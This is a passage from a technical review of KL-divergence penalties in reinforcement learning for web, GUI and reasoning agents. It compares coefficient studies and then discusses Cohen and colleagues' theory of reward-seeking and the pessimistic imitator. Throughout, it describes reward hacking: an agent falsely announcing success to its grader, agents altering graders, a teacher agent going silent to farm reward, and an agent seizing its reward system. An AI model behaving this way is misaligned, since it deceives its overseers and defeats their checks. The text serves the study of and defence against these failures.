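A larger gain came from computing the KL divergence more precisely. GRPO usually estimates it from the one token the policy chose. Zhang and Ba compute it exactly for the most likely tokens (32 in their recommended setting) and estimate the rest from a sample. With the moving average and the reference-to-policy KL, accuracy reached 42.3%. With the policy-to-reference KL, accuracy reached only 36.4%, but adding a term that shifts some probability towards less likely tokens raised it to 42.5%.

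They also point out a problem with GRPO's usual estimator. On average it gives the correct value of the policy-to-reference KL, but its gradient, which updates the policy, matches the reference-to-policy KL instead. An agent trained this way may therefore have less protection against rare actions than its written objective implies. The two directions nearly agree when the policies are close, so the difference matters most for an agent that has drifted far from the reference.

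Another choice is whether to penalize a token for divergence that occurs later. Adding the penalty to the reward, as WebGPT did, discourages an early command if it leads to pages where the agent then departs from the reference. A token-by-token penalty in the loss does not have this effect. Zhang and Ba recommend the token-by-token form for long tasks with reliable rewards. An earlier method called WARP, which combined a moving average with a penalty on the whole sequence, scored only 10.6% on their search tasks. The trade-off is less clear when the penalty is meant to guard against odd behaviour, since an agent can go wrong by entering an unfamiliar situation.

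### What recent web agents use

Recent recipes vary in whether they use a penalty. Wei and colleagues kept one when they trained on WebArena and reached 44.8% with the smaller Llama model, compared with WebRL's 42.4%. The gap is about four tasks, and the two methods differ in many other ways.

Several other papers keep the penalty. *WebFactory* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots, with a fixed KL coefficient of 0.01. *VSearcher* (2026) trains a search agent on the live web with a KL term toward a reference model. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a web agent trained with a penalty toward its frozen starting policy.

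Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) trained 1,370 configurations to find good settings for web agents in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*. They had already dropped the KL penalty after early experiments because it did not improve performance, slowed training and required extra computation. Their tasks were fairly short, with good solutions taking 2 to 10 steps. *InfoAgent* (2025) sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero for a search agent to encourage it to explore new strategies. These are reasonable grounds for dropping the penalty when the aim is a higher success rate, but they don't show whether the agent behaves oddly along the way.

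WebRL also reused old episodes and changed its tasks in every phase, so it needed more protection against forgetting. Vattikonda and colleagues trained on fresh data from the current policy, which may explain why they saw no benefit from the penalty.

*BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did not use reinforcement learning. The agent was first trained to imitate 5,300 recorded episodes. It then attempted each question four times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on correct attempts at questions it sometimes got wrong. They mixed in some of the original demonstrations to keep it from forgetting the answer format. Training on demonstrations amounts to reducing a reference-to-policy KL, with the demonstrator as the reference. It should therefore help preserve useful behavior, but it does less to prevent rare new actions.

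| Recipe | Year | Training after imitation | Restraint toward earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2025 | GRPO over whole episodes | KL penalty |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | 2025 | GRPO (Llama models) | None |
| *InfoAgent* | 2025 | GRPO | None (β = 0) |
| Yu and colleagues | 2025 | Fine-tuning on the agent's own successes | Original demonstrations mixed in |
| Zhang and Ba | 2026 | GRPO, with no imitation stage | KL penalty toward a moving average |
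| *WebFactory* | 2026 | GRPO | KL penalty, coefficient 0.01 |
| *VSearcher* | 2026 | GRPO | KL penalty toward a reference model |
| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | GRPO over whole episodes | None |
| *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* | 2026 | GRPO | KL penalty toward the frozen starting policy |

The KL coefficients in these recipes are hard to compare because *WebFactory* divides each reward by the spread within its group, while *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* only subtracts the group average.

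Recipes without a penalty can still discourage degenerate actions, for example through the choice of demonstrations. Yang and colleagues kept the shortest successful episode for each task, which should remove much pointless scrolling before reinforcement learning begins. Yu and colleagues instead kept the correct attempt with the most reasoning steps in their second stage. They did this to encourage deeper reasoning, but the rule could also favour needless steps.

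Yang and colleagues also tell the agent after each command what changed on the page, including whether an attempt to scroll failed. This lets the agent recognise when it is stuck, which a penalty toward an imitation policy doesn't help with.

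## How strong should the penalty be?

Most papers on agent training report one KL coefficient and don't show what happens at others. WebRL compared coefficients in a single-phase test and found 0.01 too weak and 1 too strong, and a few other papers have made similar comparisons. The coefficients they chose range from 0.0001 to 0.1, and some teams concluded that zero was best.

### Screen-reading agents that needed a penalty

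In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter agents to operate computers and phones by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. One vision-language model proposed the training tasks, and another judged from screenshots whether the agent had succeeded. The main runs used a β of 0.1. When the team varied β, the success rate was higher with a value between 0.01 and 1 than with either of those values or no penalty. They suggest that a weak penalty lets the agent overfit its current tasks, while a strong one limits its learning too much.

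Their grader made many mistakes, which gives the penalty something to guard against. On episodes the team labelled by hand, only 61.5% of those the grader passed had succeeded, even after the team had it vote four times and hid the agent's own comments from it. For an earlier version that read the comments, the share was only 44.3%, because the agent sometimes announced a success that hadn't happened.

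The reward in *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a different flaw. The agent learned from recordings instead of live websites and apps. It saw a recorded screen, proposed an action, and earned most of its reward only if the action matched the recorded one. But often more than one next step is sensible. If the person in the recording opened a menu and the agent used the search box, the agent scored almost nothing.

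The team tried four penalty coefficients on a 3-billion-parameter model, starting from a policy trained by imitation. The table gives percentages. A step counts as correct on four attempts if at least one is right.

| Training | Web steps, one attempt | Web steps, four attempts | Phone steps, one attempt | Phone steps, four attempts | Live phone tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 32.0 | 41.3 | 44.5 | 64.6 | 13.0 |
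| β = 0 | 43.8 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 58.0 | 21.7 |
| β = 0.001 | 42.7 | 50.2 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 25.2 |
| β = 0.01 | 43.4 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
| β = 0.05 | 41.4 | 51.1 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 20.0 |

On phone steps, reinforcement learning without a penalty raised single-attempt success by about 5 points but lowered four-attempt success by more than 6. The agent became more consistent but lost some correct actions it used to find on later tries. A penalty coefficient of 0.001 prevented that loss and also gave the best single-attempt score.

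The best coefficient also depends on how people will use the agent. If it gets several tries and something can pick out the good one, the larger values look fine. With only one try, a coefficient of 0.001 was best on phone steps, while no penalty was slightly better on web steps.

The differences on live tasks are small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 115 tasks, so the lead of β = 0.001 over no penalty would be four tasks. The 6-point gap on phone steps is stronger evidence, since it amounts to about 24 of 398 steps. In a second pair of runs, which started from a policy trained with a simpler form of imitation, 0.001 also did better than zero on every measure.

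GUI-Libra reports that training reward rose almost identically with and without the penalty, so the reward curve alone would not have revealed the difference between the runs. Across saved checkpoints, the correlation between accuracy on recorded steps and success on live tasks was 0.89 with a penalty and 0.63 without one. The stronger correlation is useful because recorded tests take far fewer resources to run than live ones.

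They back this up with a theorem. The penalty limits how far the agent strays from the recorded screens, and recorded accuracy predicts live success better when the agent stays near them. The qualitative argument is convincing, but the bound is too loose to use. One term is H√(2ε)/ρ, where H is the number of steps, ε is the allowed KL on each screen and ρ is the probability of the rarest screen in the data. With 20 steps, 0.01 nats and 40,000 equally common screens, this term is about 113,000, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless the total is close to 1.

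### A small pool of tasks

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that the penalty matters most when an agent keeps returning to the same few tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, and the agent attempted every task 32 times in each of the 90 training steps, or 2,880 times per task.

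Because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, a group teaches nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both outcomes is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a hard task with a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Late in training the opposite problem appears, because the agent passes almost everything. By then it has also repeated its successful solutions so often that it has largely stopped trying others. Pu and colleagues accept that recipes with plenty of fresh tasks can do without a penalty, but they think a small pool of tasks needs a light one.

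They used a β of 0.0001 toward the frozen base model, then retrained without it.

| Measure after 90 steps | β = 0.0001 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success on test tasks | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| Success on development tasks | 87.3% | 81.6% |
| Average training reward | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Entropy | 0.217 | 0.038 |
| Gradient norm | 0.014 | 47,000 |

The two runs learned almost identically for the first half of training. The unpenalised agent's entropy collapsed and its development score stalled only after about step 70. If the experiment had stopped at step 45, the penalty would have appeared to do nothing. When a team drops the penalty after early tests, as Vattikonda and colleagues reported doing, those tests may have been too short to show its effect.

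Pu and colleagues did only one run of each kind because they lacked the resources to repeat the training with other random seeds. They estimate that chance in the evaluation alone accounts for about half a point. A gradient norm of 47,000 suggests that the unpenalised run became unstable, and another run might not have.

A penalty this light also can't hold up entropy by itself. In another variant, Pu and colleagues kept the penalty but made two updates from each batch of attempts instead of one. Entropy fell to 0.036 and test success to 62.1%, worse than with no penalty at all. (They point out that the change also doubled the number of updates and made each one noisier, so it isn't clear which of these did the damage.)

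The same team later trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software, using 5,639 tasks and a β of 0.01. The coefficient was a hundred times larger than before, even though the task pool was also larger. If a small pool were the main reason for a strong penalty, the larger pool should have needed a weaker one. But the team didn't test other values in that setting, so 0.01 may just have been a value that worked.

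### The case for removing it

Developers of mathematical reasoning models, by contrast, have often used a weak penalty or none. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages, allowing longer answers in each. In the first stage they used a KL penalty toward the original model, with a β of 0.001. They then ran the second stage twice, once with the same penalty and once without.

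The penalty quickly pulled the model back toward the original, in effect undoing the first stage. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stopped improving much. The team set β to zero for all the models they released.

This is good evidence against keeping a fixed reference throughout a long run. It is weaker evidence against the penalty in general, because the comparison was only between the old reference and no reference. The second stage could have used the first-stage model as its new reference, as WebRL does after every phase.

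The unpenalised model also had another restraint, an entropy bonus that the Skywork team used in both runs. The bonus's weight rose whenever entropy fell below a target of 0.2. The team adjusted the weight automatically because fixed weights worked badly. Of the five they tried, the smallest let entropy sink toward zero, and the other four eventually made it rise sharply until the model broke down. With the same weight, entropy fell on one set of mathematics problems and rose on another. Removing the KL penalty therefore still left the team with a coefficient to tune, the weight of the entropy bonus.

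In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of a much stronger penalty. They wanted to keep a 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning easy for a weaker partner to follow. In tandem training, the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original write a solution together, with a coin flip at each word deciding which one continues. The reward depends on whether the joint solution is correct. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with ordinary GRPO plus a KL penalty toward the same frozen copy.

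In the next table, a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is correct. Surprise is the average negative log-probability per token, in nats, that the frozen copy assigns to the trained model's reasoning, so lower surprise means the frozen copy rates that reasoning as more likely.

| Training | Solved alone | Solved when taking turns with the frozen copy | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
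| GRPO, stopped at step 120 | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

At 0.001 the penalty made no visible difference. At 0.1 it made the reasoning more familiar but lowered the solve rate by more than five points. Stopping ordinary GRPO early gave the same surprise as the 0.1 penalty, 0.114, with a solve rate 3 points higher. The margins of error are about 2 points each, so that gap could be chance, but it fits the finding of Gao and colleagues that a penalty may achieve little more than stopping at the right time. Tandem training gave a better trade-off than either, because it kept nearly all of GRPO's ability and let the frozen copy do half the work with almost no loss.

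In a third group of experiments, agents fell into repetition, which the researchers delayed or prevented by means other than a stronger KL penalty. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three simple games and on WebShop. In a game about choosing between two uncertain payoffs, the agents first reasoned about their options in varied ways but ended up repeating fixed phrases. The team calls this an "Echo Trap" because the model trains on its own outputs and keeps reinforcing whatever phrasing happened to earn a reward.

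StarPO-S, the stabilised version of StarPO, trains only on the tasks whose results vary most between attempts. In one game, keeping the most varied 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. StarPO-S also uses a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, and separate upper and lower clipping limits. None of these changes holds the agent near a reference policy, and the PPO and GRPO objectives written out in the paper have no KL term.

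These results don't apply directly to web agents. WebShop was the only web task of the four, and the agents improved on it without collapsing, even before the team added the new measures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing knowledge of language and its high initial rewards.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they studied different conditions. Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, so a reasoning model has less to gain from exploiting its grader. The graders in *ZeroGUI* and *GUI-Libra* were often wrong, and the agent in *Explore More, Drift Less* had reliable tests but very few tasks. A sensible starting point is to keep a light penalty when the reward is unreliable or the tasks repeat, and to consider dropping it when neither is true and something else maintains variety. None of these papers varied grader quality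 or the number of tasks together with β, so this is only a plausible reading of separate experiments.

### Why a coefficient does not transfer

The same value, 0.001, did best on live phone tasks in one paper, stalled progress in another and made no difference in a third.

| Study | Task | Reference | Values compared | Highest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZeroGUI* | Using a computer | Starting agent | 0, 0.01, 1 and a value in between | The value in between |
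| *GUI-Libra* | Using a phone or website | Policy after imitation | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.001 on live tasks |
| Pu and colleagues | Operating apps through code | Base model | 0, 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1* | Mathematics | Model before the first stage | 0, 0.001 | 0 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Mathematics | Base model | Ordinary GRPO, 0.001, 0.1 | Ordinary GRPO, level with 0.001 |

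Some of this is noise, but β also means something different in each system.

The right β depends partly on the scale of the reward. With GRPO's usual rescaling, the gap in reward between a pass and a fail changes as the agent improves. It is 2 at a 50% success rate and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so the same β restrains the agent less than half as much at those extremes as at 50%.

Groups in which every attempt has the same result have the opposite effect, because they contribute no reward signal but the penalty still applies to them. The Skywork team discard such groups partly because they increase the penalty's relative weight. With 32 attempts per group and the final training reward of 0.997 in Pu and colleagues' main run, about 9% of groups would contain both successes and failures if all tasks were equally easy. In the other 91%, only the penalty would change the policy.

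Episode length matters because the limit of 1/β applies to the total divergence of an episode. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the limit is 10 nats. That averages 0.2 nats per token over a 50-token answer, but 0.0009 over the 10,979 tokens of an average AppWorld episode. An agent in *GUI-Libra* earns a reward for each action, so in a task with 20 actions the limit applies to each of the 20 separately.

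The penalty's strength also depends on how the training code averages it. If the code divides the total penalty by the number of tokens before subtracting it from the episode's reward, β is weaker by a factor of the episode's length. GRPO's original loss instead averages both the reward term and the penalty within each response. A token in a 1,000-token response then counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response, so training corrects each odd token less when an agent rambles or loops. Pu and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all the tokens in a batch. When they went back to averaging by response, their agent's test success fell by 5.4 points.

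Even the formula for estimating the KL changes what β does. GRPO's usual estimator pushes the log-probability of a chosen token up or down in proportion to

π_ref/π − 1

The ZeroGUI team replaced it with half the square of the log-ratio, for which the push is

ln(π_ref/π)

On the checkout page from the first section, the reference resubmits the form 1% of the time and the trained policy does so 80% of the time. The push on that action is −0.99 with GRPO's estimator and −4.38 with the replacement. GRPO's push against an action never goes below −1, however rare the action was under the reference, but its push to restore an abandoned action has no limit. Clicking, which fell from 90% to 10%, gets +8 from GRPO's estimator and +2.2 from the replacement.

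With GRPO's estimator, the KL penalty resists a new behavior mainly on the rare occasions when the agent tries the old one, and the resulting updates are large and erratic. Replacing the estimator made training steadier and raised the success rate slightly, from 26.1% to 27.2%.

Finally, the penalty for succeeding is larger when the reference is worse at the task. The 3-billion-parameter model in *GUI-Libra* completed 3.5% of live phone tasks before any training and 13.0% after imitation. If every task were equally hard, a policy that always succeeded would have a KL divergence of at least 3.4 nats from the model before training and 2.0 nats from the model after imitation. At the same β, the minimum penalty would be about 1.6 times as large with the earlier model as the reference.

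### Success is not a measure of sensible behaviour

None of these comparisons counted degenerate actions at different values of β. *ZeroGUI* reports success rates for its sweep, *GUI-Libra* and *Explore More, Drift Less* also report entropy, and the Skywork report also includes the KL divergence.

Jiao and colleagues came closest, since they measured how predictable the reasoning was under the original model. But that measures style, averaged over every token, so an agent could write ordinary reasoning and then take the wrong action.

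Wang and colleagues found the repetition by reading what their agents wrote, but they didn't relate it to β. The ZeroGUI team also describe odd actions. When asked to make a code editor's tabs wrap onto several lines, their starting agent instead tried to change the tab size, typed the new number in front of the old one, and then repeated the mistake. The trained agent selected the existing value before typing and completed the task. As with WebRL's scrolling, training corrected a fault that the starting model already had.

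Entropy is a poor substitute for looking at the actions, because an agent that always takes the sensible route and an agent that always scrolls both have an entropy near zero. A sudden fall in entropy is a useful warning about training, but the developer can't tell from it which of these agents the run has produced.

The coefficients that gave the best success rates are too small to rule out degenerate behavior. By the same 1/β limit, a β of 0.001 allows up to 1,000 nats in an episode, and 0.0001 allows up to 10,000. Always doing something that the reference does once in a million episodes takes only 13.8 nats. Dividing rewards by their spread loosens the limit further. Real policies may stay far below the limit, as the Skywork model did when it returned almost to its reference, but the developer can't tell from β alone how far a policy has moved.

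### What to log

The first thing to record is therefore each episode's total KL from a fixed reference. This is useful even when β is zero, because the reference can score the agent's tokens without affecting training. If the reference changes during training, the log should also include the distance from the original policy, since small updates can add up to a large change that the KL from the current reference doesn't show.

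An average over tokens can hide a single strange decision, so the log should also include the highest and lowest log-ratio of any token, which ZeroGUI tracked during training. A very high value marks a token the agent is now much more likely to produce than the reference is, and a very low value marks one the agent has nearly stopped producing. Saving the pages and commands where these values occur lets a person review the specific decisions.

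To check that training is healthy, Wang and colleagues recommend watching the spread of rewards within groups, entropy and the gradient norm. In one game, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. By the time the gradient norm spiked, recovery was unlikely. A falling spread can also mean that the agent has mastered its tasks, so it helps to record separately how many groups have only passes, only failures or a mix.

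Measuring success requires both a grader that was not used in training and success rates for single attempts and for four attempts. In *GUI-Libra*, the training reward showed no sign of a problem, and the loss of variety was clearest in the four-attempt scores.

Developers should also count the degenerate actions themselves: malformed commands, repeated actions that leave the page unchanged, episodes that end with nothing done, and attempts to alter the grader. Running the reference on the same tasks shows which of these behaviors are new. Even if an action never appears in n independent episodes, we can only be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. For the 2,880 attempts in one of Pu and colleagues' training steps, that limit is about one in a thousand, which would still be too high a rate for an agent that makes payments.

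## What goes wrong when the reference is only an imitation of trusted behaviour?

Penalising an agent's distance from its reference policy is useful only if the reference behaves acceptably. Developers usually trust certain people, such as the shoppers who recorded demonstrations, and train a model to imitate them. The penalty keeps the agent close to the model, which may allow actions those people would never take. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent will find and exploit that difference, and that more demonstrations do little to prevent this.

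### The argument

If a proxy reward differs even rarely from what the designers want, a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward is likely to be bad. In the extreme case, an agent could take control of the system that computes its reward and permanently set the reward to its maximum. A guard should therefore at least prevent the agent from earning near-maximal reward.

The imitator is also uncertain, because recordings of people don't show what those people would do in situations they never faced. A careful imitator has to give some probability to actions they would never take, because the data doesn't rule those actions out. Reinforcement learning can then make one of these actions common.

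Cohen and colleagues also claim that policies with nearly the highest reward have short descriptions, since "search for whatever scores best" is a short instruction even when the resulting behaviour is elaborate. A careful imitator follows Occam's razor and gives simple behaviours more probability than complicated ones. It therefore gives reward-seeking more probability than most other strange behaviour, so an agent can adopt reward-seeking while adding relatively few nats of KL divergence.

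An imitator sampled without further optimisation would seldom act this way. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would itself be an extinction risk. The problem arises when reinforcement learning searches through the behaviours the imitator permits.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A KL penalty toward an imitator can miss actions that the trusted person would never take. Suppose the trusted person never deletes a customer's account, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly also has a 1% chance of deleting the account, yet its penalty is zero.

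The KL from the person to the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. The KL from the agent to the imitator is zero. But the KL from the agent to the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the person has zero probability of doing. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality, by which the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third.

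Imitation training reduces KL(person‖imitator), which penalises the model for giving a low probability to what the person did. Giving a small probability to things the person never did adds very little to this divergence. The penalty in reinforcement learning limits KL(agent‖imitator), but KL(agent‖person) can be arbitrarily large even when both of these divergences are small.

More data helps in a familiar situation, but slowly. Suppose an imitator begins by treating every possible rate of deletion as equally likely. After n demonstrations without a deletion, it gives a deletion in the next one a probability of 1/(n + 2), so an agent that always deletes has a KL divergence of ln(n + 2) nats from it. That is 6.9 nats after a thousand demonstrations and 13.8 after a million, but only 0.69 with none. A real imitator also generalises from other situations, so its probabilities in a new situation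 depend on the assumptions it starts with.

### The theorem and its proof

Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction, which predicts actions by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every program that could have produced the recorded actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so ten extra bits cut the starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. Programs that predicted the recorded actions well then gain weight.

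The theorem concerns the first time an event happens. The event can be anything a program could recognise from the history so far, but it should be simple, meaning that a short program can recognise it.

Any program that imitates people has a switching version that behaves identically until the event occurs, and from then on searches for high-reward actions and takes them. The switching version needs extra code to recognise the event, compute the reward and run the search up to a chosen target. If this code adds Δ bits, the switching version starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

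Until the event occurs, the two versions make exactly the same predictions. No recording can favour one over the other, however long it is, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. Since every program has a switching version, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight lies on programs that start seeking reward when the event occurs. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. Taking logarithms,

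KL(reward-seeking policy‖imitator) ≤ Δ · ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit

(The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms that gives a looser bound of 1.44 nats per bit, but the proof supports the tighter one.)

This bound applies to the rest of the agent's lifetime. If the switch takes 100 bits, it adds at most 69 nats of KL divergence. A KL budget of 0.01 nats per token would reach that total in about 7,000 tokens. An agent that can wait can copy the imitator until the event occurs, which adds no KL divergence and leaves its whole budget for the switch.

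How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ, for which the paper gives no figure. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part as small, with enough code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But if all the extra code came to 100 bytes, or 800 bits, the bound would be about 555 nats. WebGPT's budget was far below this, so the theorem would not show it to be unsafe, but the limit implied by a β of 0.001 is above it. The KL divergence actually needed could also be well below the bound, and program lengths depend on the programming language, so a developer can't use the theorem to choose a budget.

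### Why more demonstrations barely raise the safe limit

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound. Extra data helps only by covering more simple events. Once an event is in the recordings, the imitator has evidence of how people respond to it, and the events that remain unprecedented take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in the second month of your life.

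They prove that this effect is extremely slow. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even ln(ln t). The proof only needs to count time steps. The event "the history is now T steps long" is always new when it happens, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing T. Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10^10, have very short descriptions, and however much time has passed, there is always another such number ahead.

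The proof doesn't limit how long this could take, though, and an agent that runs for an afternoon will never reach step 10^(10^10). In practice, the risk depends on how often simple new events occur while an agent is in use. The evidence on this is informal. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Web agents probably face something similar, since sites change their layouts and each new year brings dates that no demonstration contains.

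### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The reference was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, and the same model wrote the student's replies. A classifier scored the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received these scores as reward until the transcript reached 256 tokens. The reward was based on the student's happiness, which is a plausible sign of good teaching in ordinary conversations.

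They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a strength that worked. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible beside the reward, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never started to learn. They therefore built a fixed KL budget into the network. For each token, the network chooses what fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the network's preferred probabilities with Mixtral's until the divergence matches that choice. Over the first half of training, the budget rose from zero to its final value, which was 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

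With 20 nats of KL divergence allowed, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student also gave empty replies. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. A cheerful reply would earn more, but silent exchanges are so short that many more fit into one transcript. For example, if a friendly exchange took 50 tokens and earned 0.9, five would earn 4.5. If a silent exchange took 8 tokens, 32 would earn 16. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more exchanges.

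The agent used much of its KL budget on the first few empty lines, to which Mixtral assigned low probability. Once those lines were in the transcript, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agent could stay silent while using little more of its budget. The reward-seeking policy in the theorem likewise incurs most of its KL divergence when it switches. The 10-nat agents used nearly all their budget on the switch to silence, but they succeeded only some of the time and had too little left for the change in spacing.

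GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The first percentage in each table cell is the share of comparisons won by the first policy named in that row.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. Mixtral | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. Mixtral | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

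The margins of error are between 2 and 5 points, so chance can't explain the preferences. Ten nats of reinforcement learning made the teacher worse, and 20 nats made it worse still.

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence from Mixtral allowed per token. The 10-nat agents still left about the same share of their replies empty, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty. Once an agent has used the divergence needed to switch to empty replies, a longer conversation just gives it more time to be silent. The team concludes that developers should consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

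### How far the experiment supports the theory

Using GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge is a minor weakness. It may rate teachers differently than people would, but anyone who reads the transcripts can see the silence.

More important is the small scale of the test, which used one model, one task and seven training runs. The team discarded one 10-nat run because that agent earned much less reward than the others. That makes sense if the aim is to learn what a well-optimised agent does, but in that run, training with a 10-nat budget didn't end in silence.

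The experiment also leaves out a step of the argument. In the theorem, the agent's behaviour is simple because seeking the highest reward is a simple rule. The behaviour in the experiment was silence, which is simple whatever the reward and happened to earn a high one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified the link between high reward and simplicity. They do show that an optimiser can steer a real language model into a simple pattern and keep it there with only a small KL penalty.

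It is less certain that the gap between the imitator and real people made the silence possible. The team argues that it did, because e^10 is about 22,000 and it seems implausible that one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. If such conversations are rarer than that, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. But that calculation assumes an agent that is always silent. The 10-nat agents were silent only some of the time, which a divergence of 10 nats allows even when the behaviour is rarer than one in 22,000. The 20-nat agents were silent more reliably, but for them the matching figure is one in 485 million. Text from the web also includes blank worksheets and script templates, so a perfect model of that text might have allowed silence just as easily. Counting the transcripts with silent teachers in the training data would help settle the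 matter.

A more basic objection is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. A neural network might be overconfident and give simple new behaviours far less probability than the ideal imitator does. The penalty would then protect better than the theorem suggests. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure here is a reason to worry about learners as they become more careful and open-minded. They also cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. The Mixtral result is better evidence than this analogy.

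### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy keeps the penalty but changes the reference policy. It comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which presents an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action.

This pessimistic imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These minimums add up to less than one whenever the kept models disagree, and with the leftover probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

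Suppose that an agent reaches an unfamiliar account page and has three models of what the demonstrator would do.

| | Weight | Confirm | Go back | Delete account | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | | 0.855 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.01 | | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
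| Pessimistic, α = 0.1 | | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The ordinary imitator averages the models, so the unlikely Model C alone gives deletion a probability of 2%. An agent could then always delete the account at a KL of 3.9 nats. The pessimistic imitator gives deletion zero probability if even one plausible model rules it out, so an agent could not delete the account under any finite KL budget.

The guarantee has a one-line proof. If the true model of the demonstrator is among those the imitator keeps, the minimum for each action can't exceed the demonstrator's real probability. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only raise the divergence, so

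KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator)

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. This fixes the failure in the coin example. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The guarantee holds only if the imitator keeps the true model. With α at 0.1, the imitator in the table drops Model C. If Model C was the true one, the imitator gives confirming a probability of 0.80 instead of the correct 0.50. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most α divided by that model's starting weight. If that weight is one in a million, α must be below 10⁻⁸ to keep this bound below 1%. A smaller α also makes the imitator ask more often.

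The guarantee also doesn't make a loose budget safe. Under the earlier bound on rare events, the agent can still often take actions that the demonstrator rarely takes. Only actions that the demonstrator would never take are ruled out entirely.

### How often would it ask?

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer over time, in the sense that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over infinitely many steps, is finite. They also ran a toy simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves after finding strong evidence that the recommendations no longer follow their preferences.

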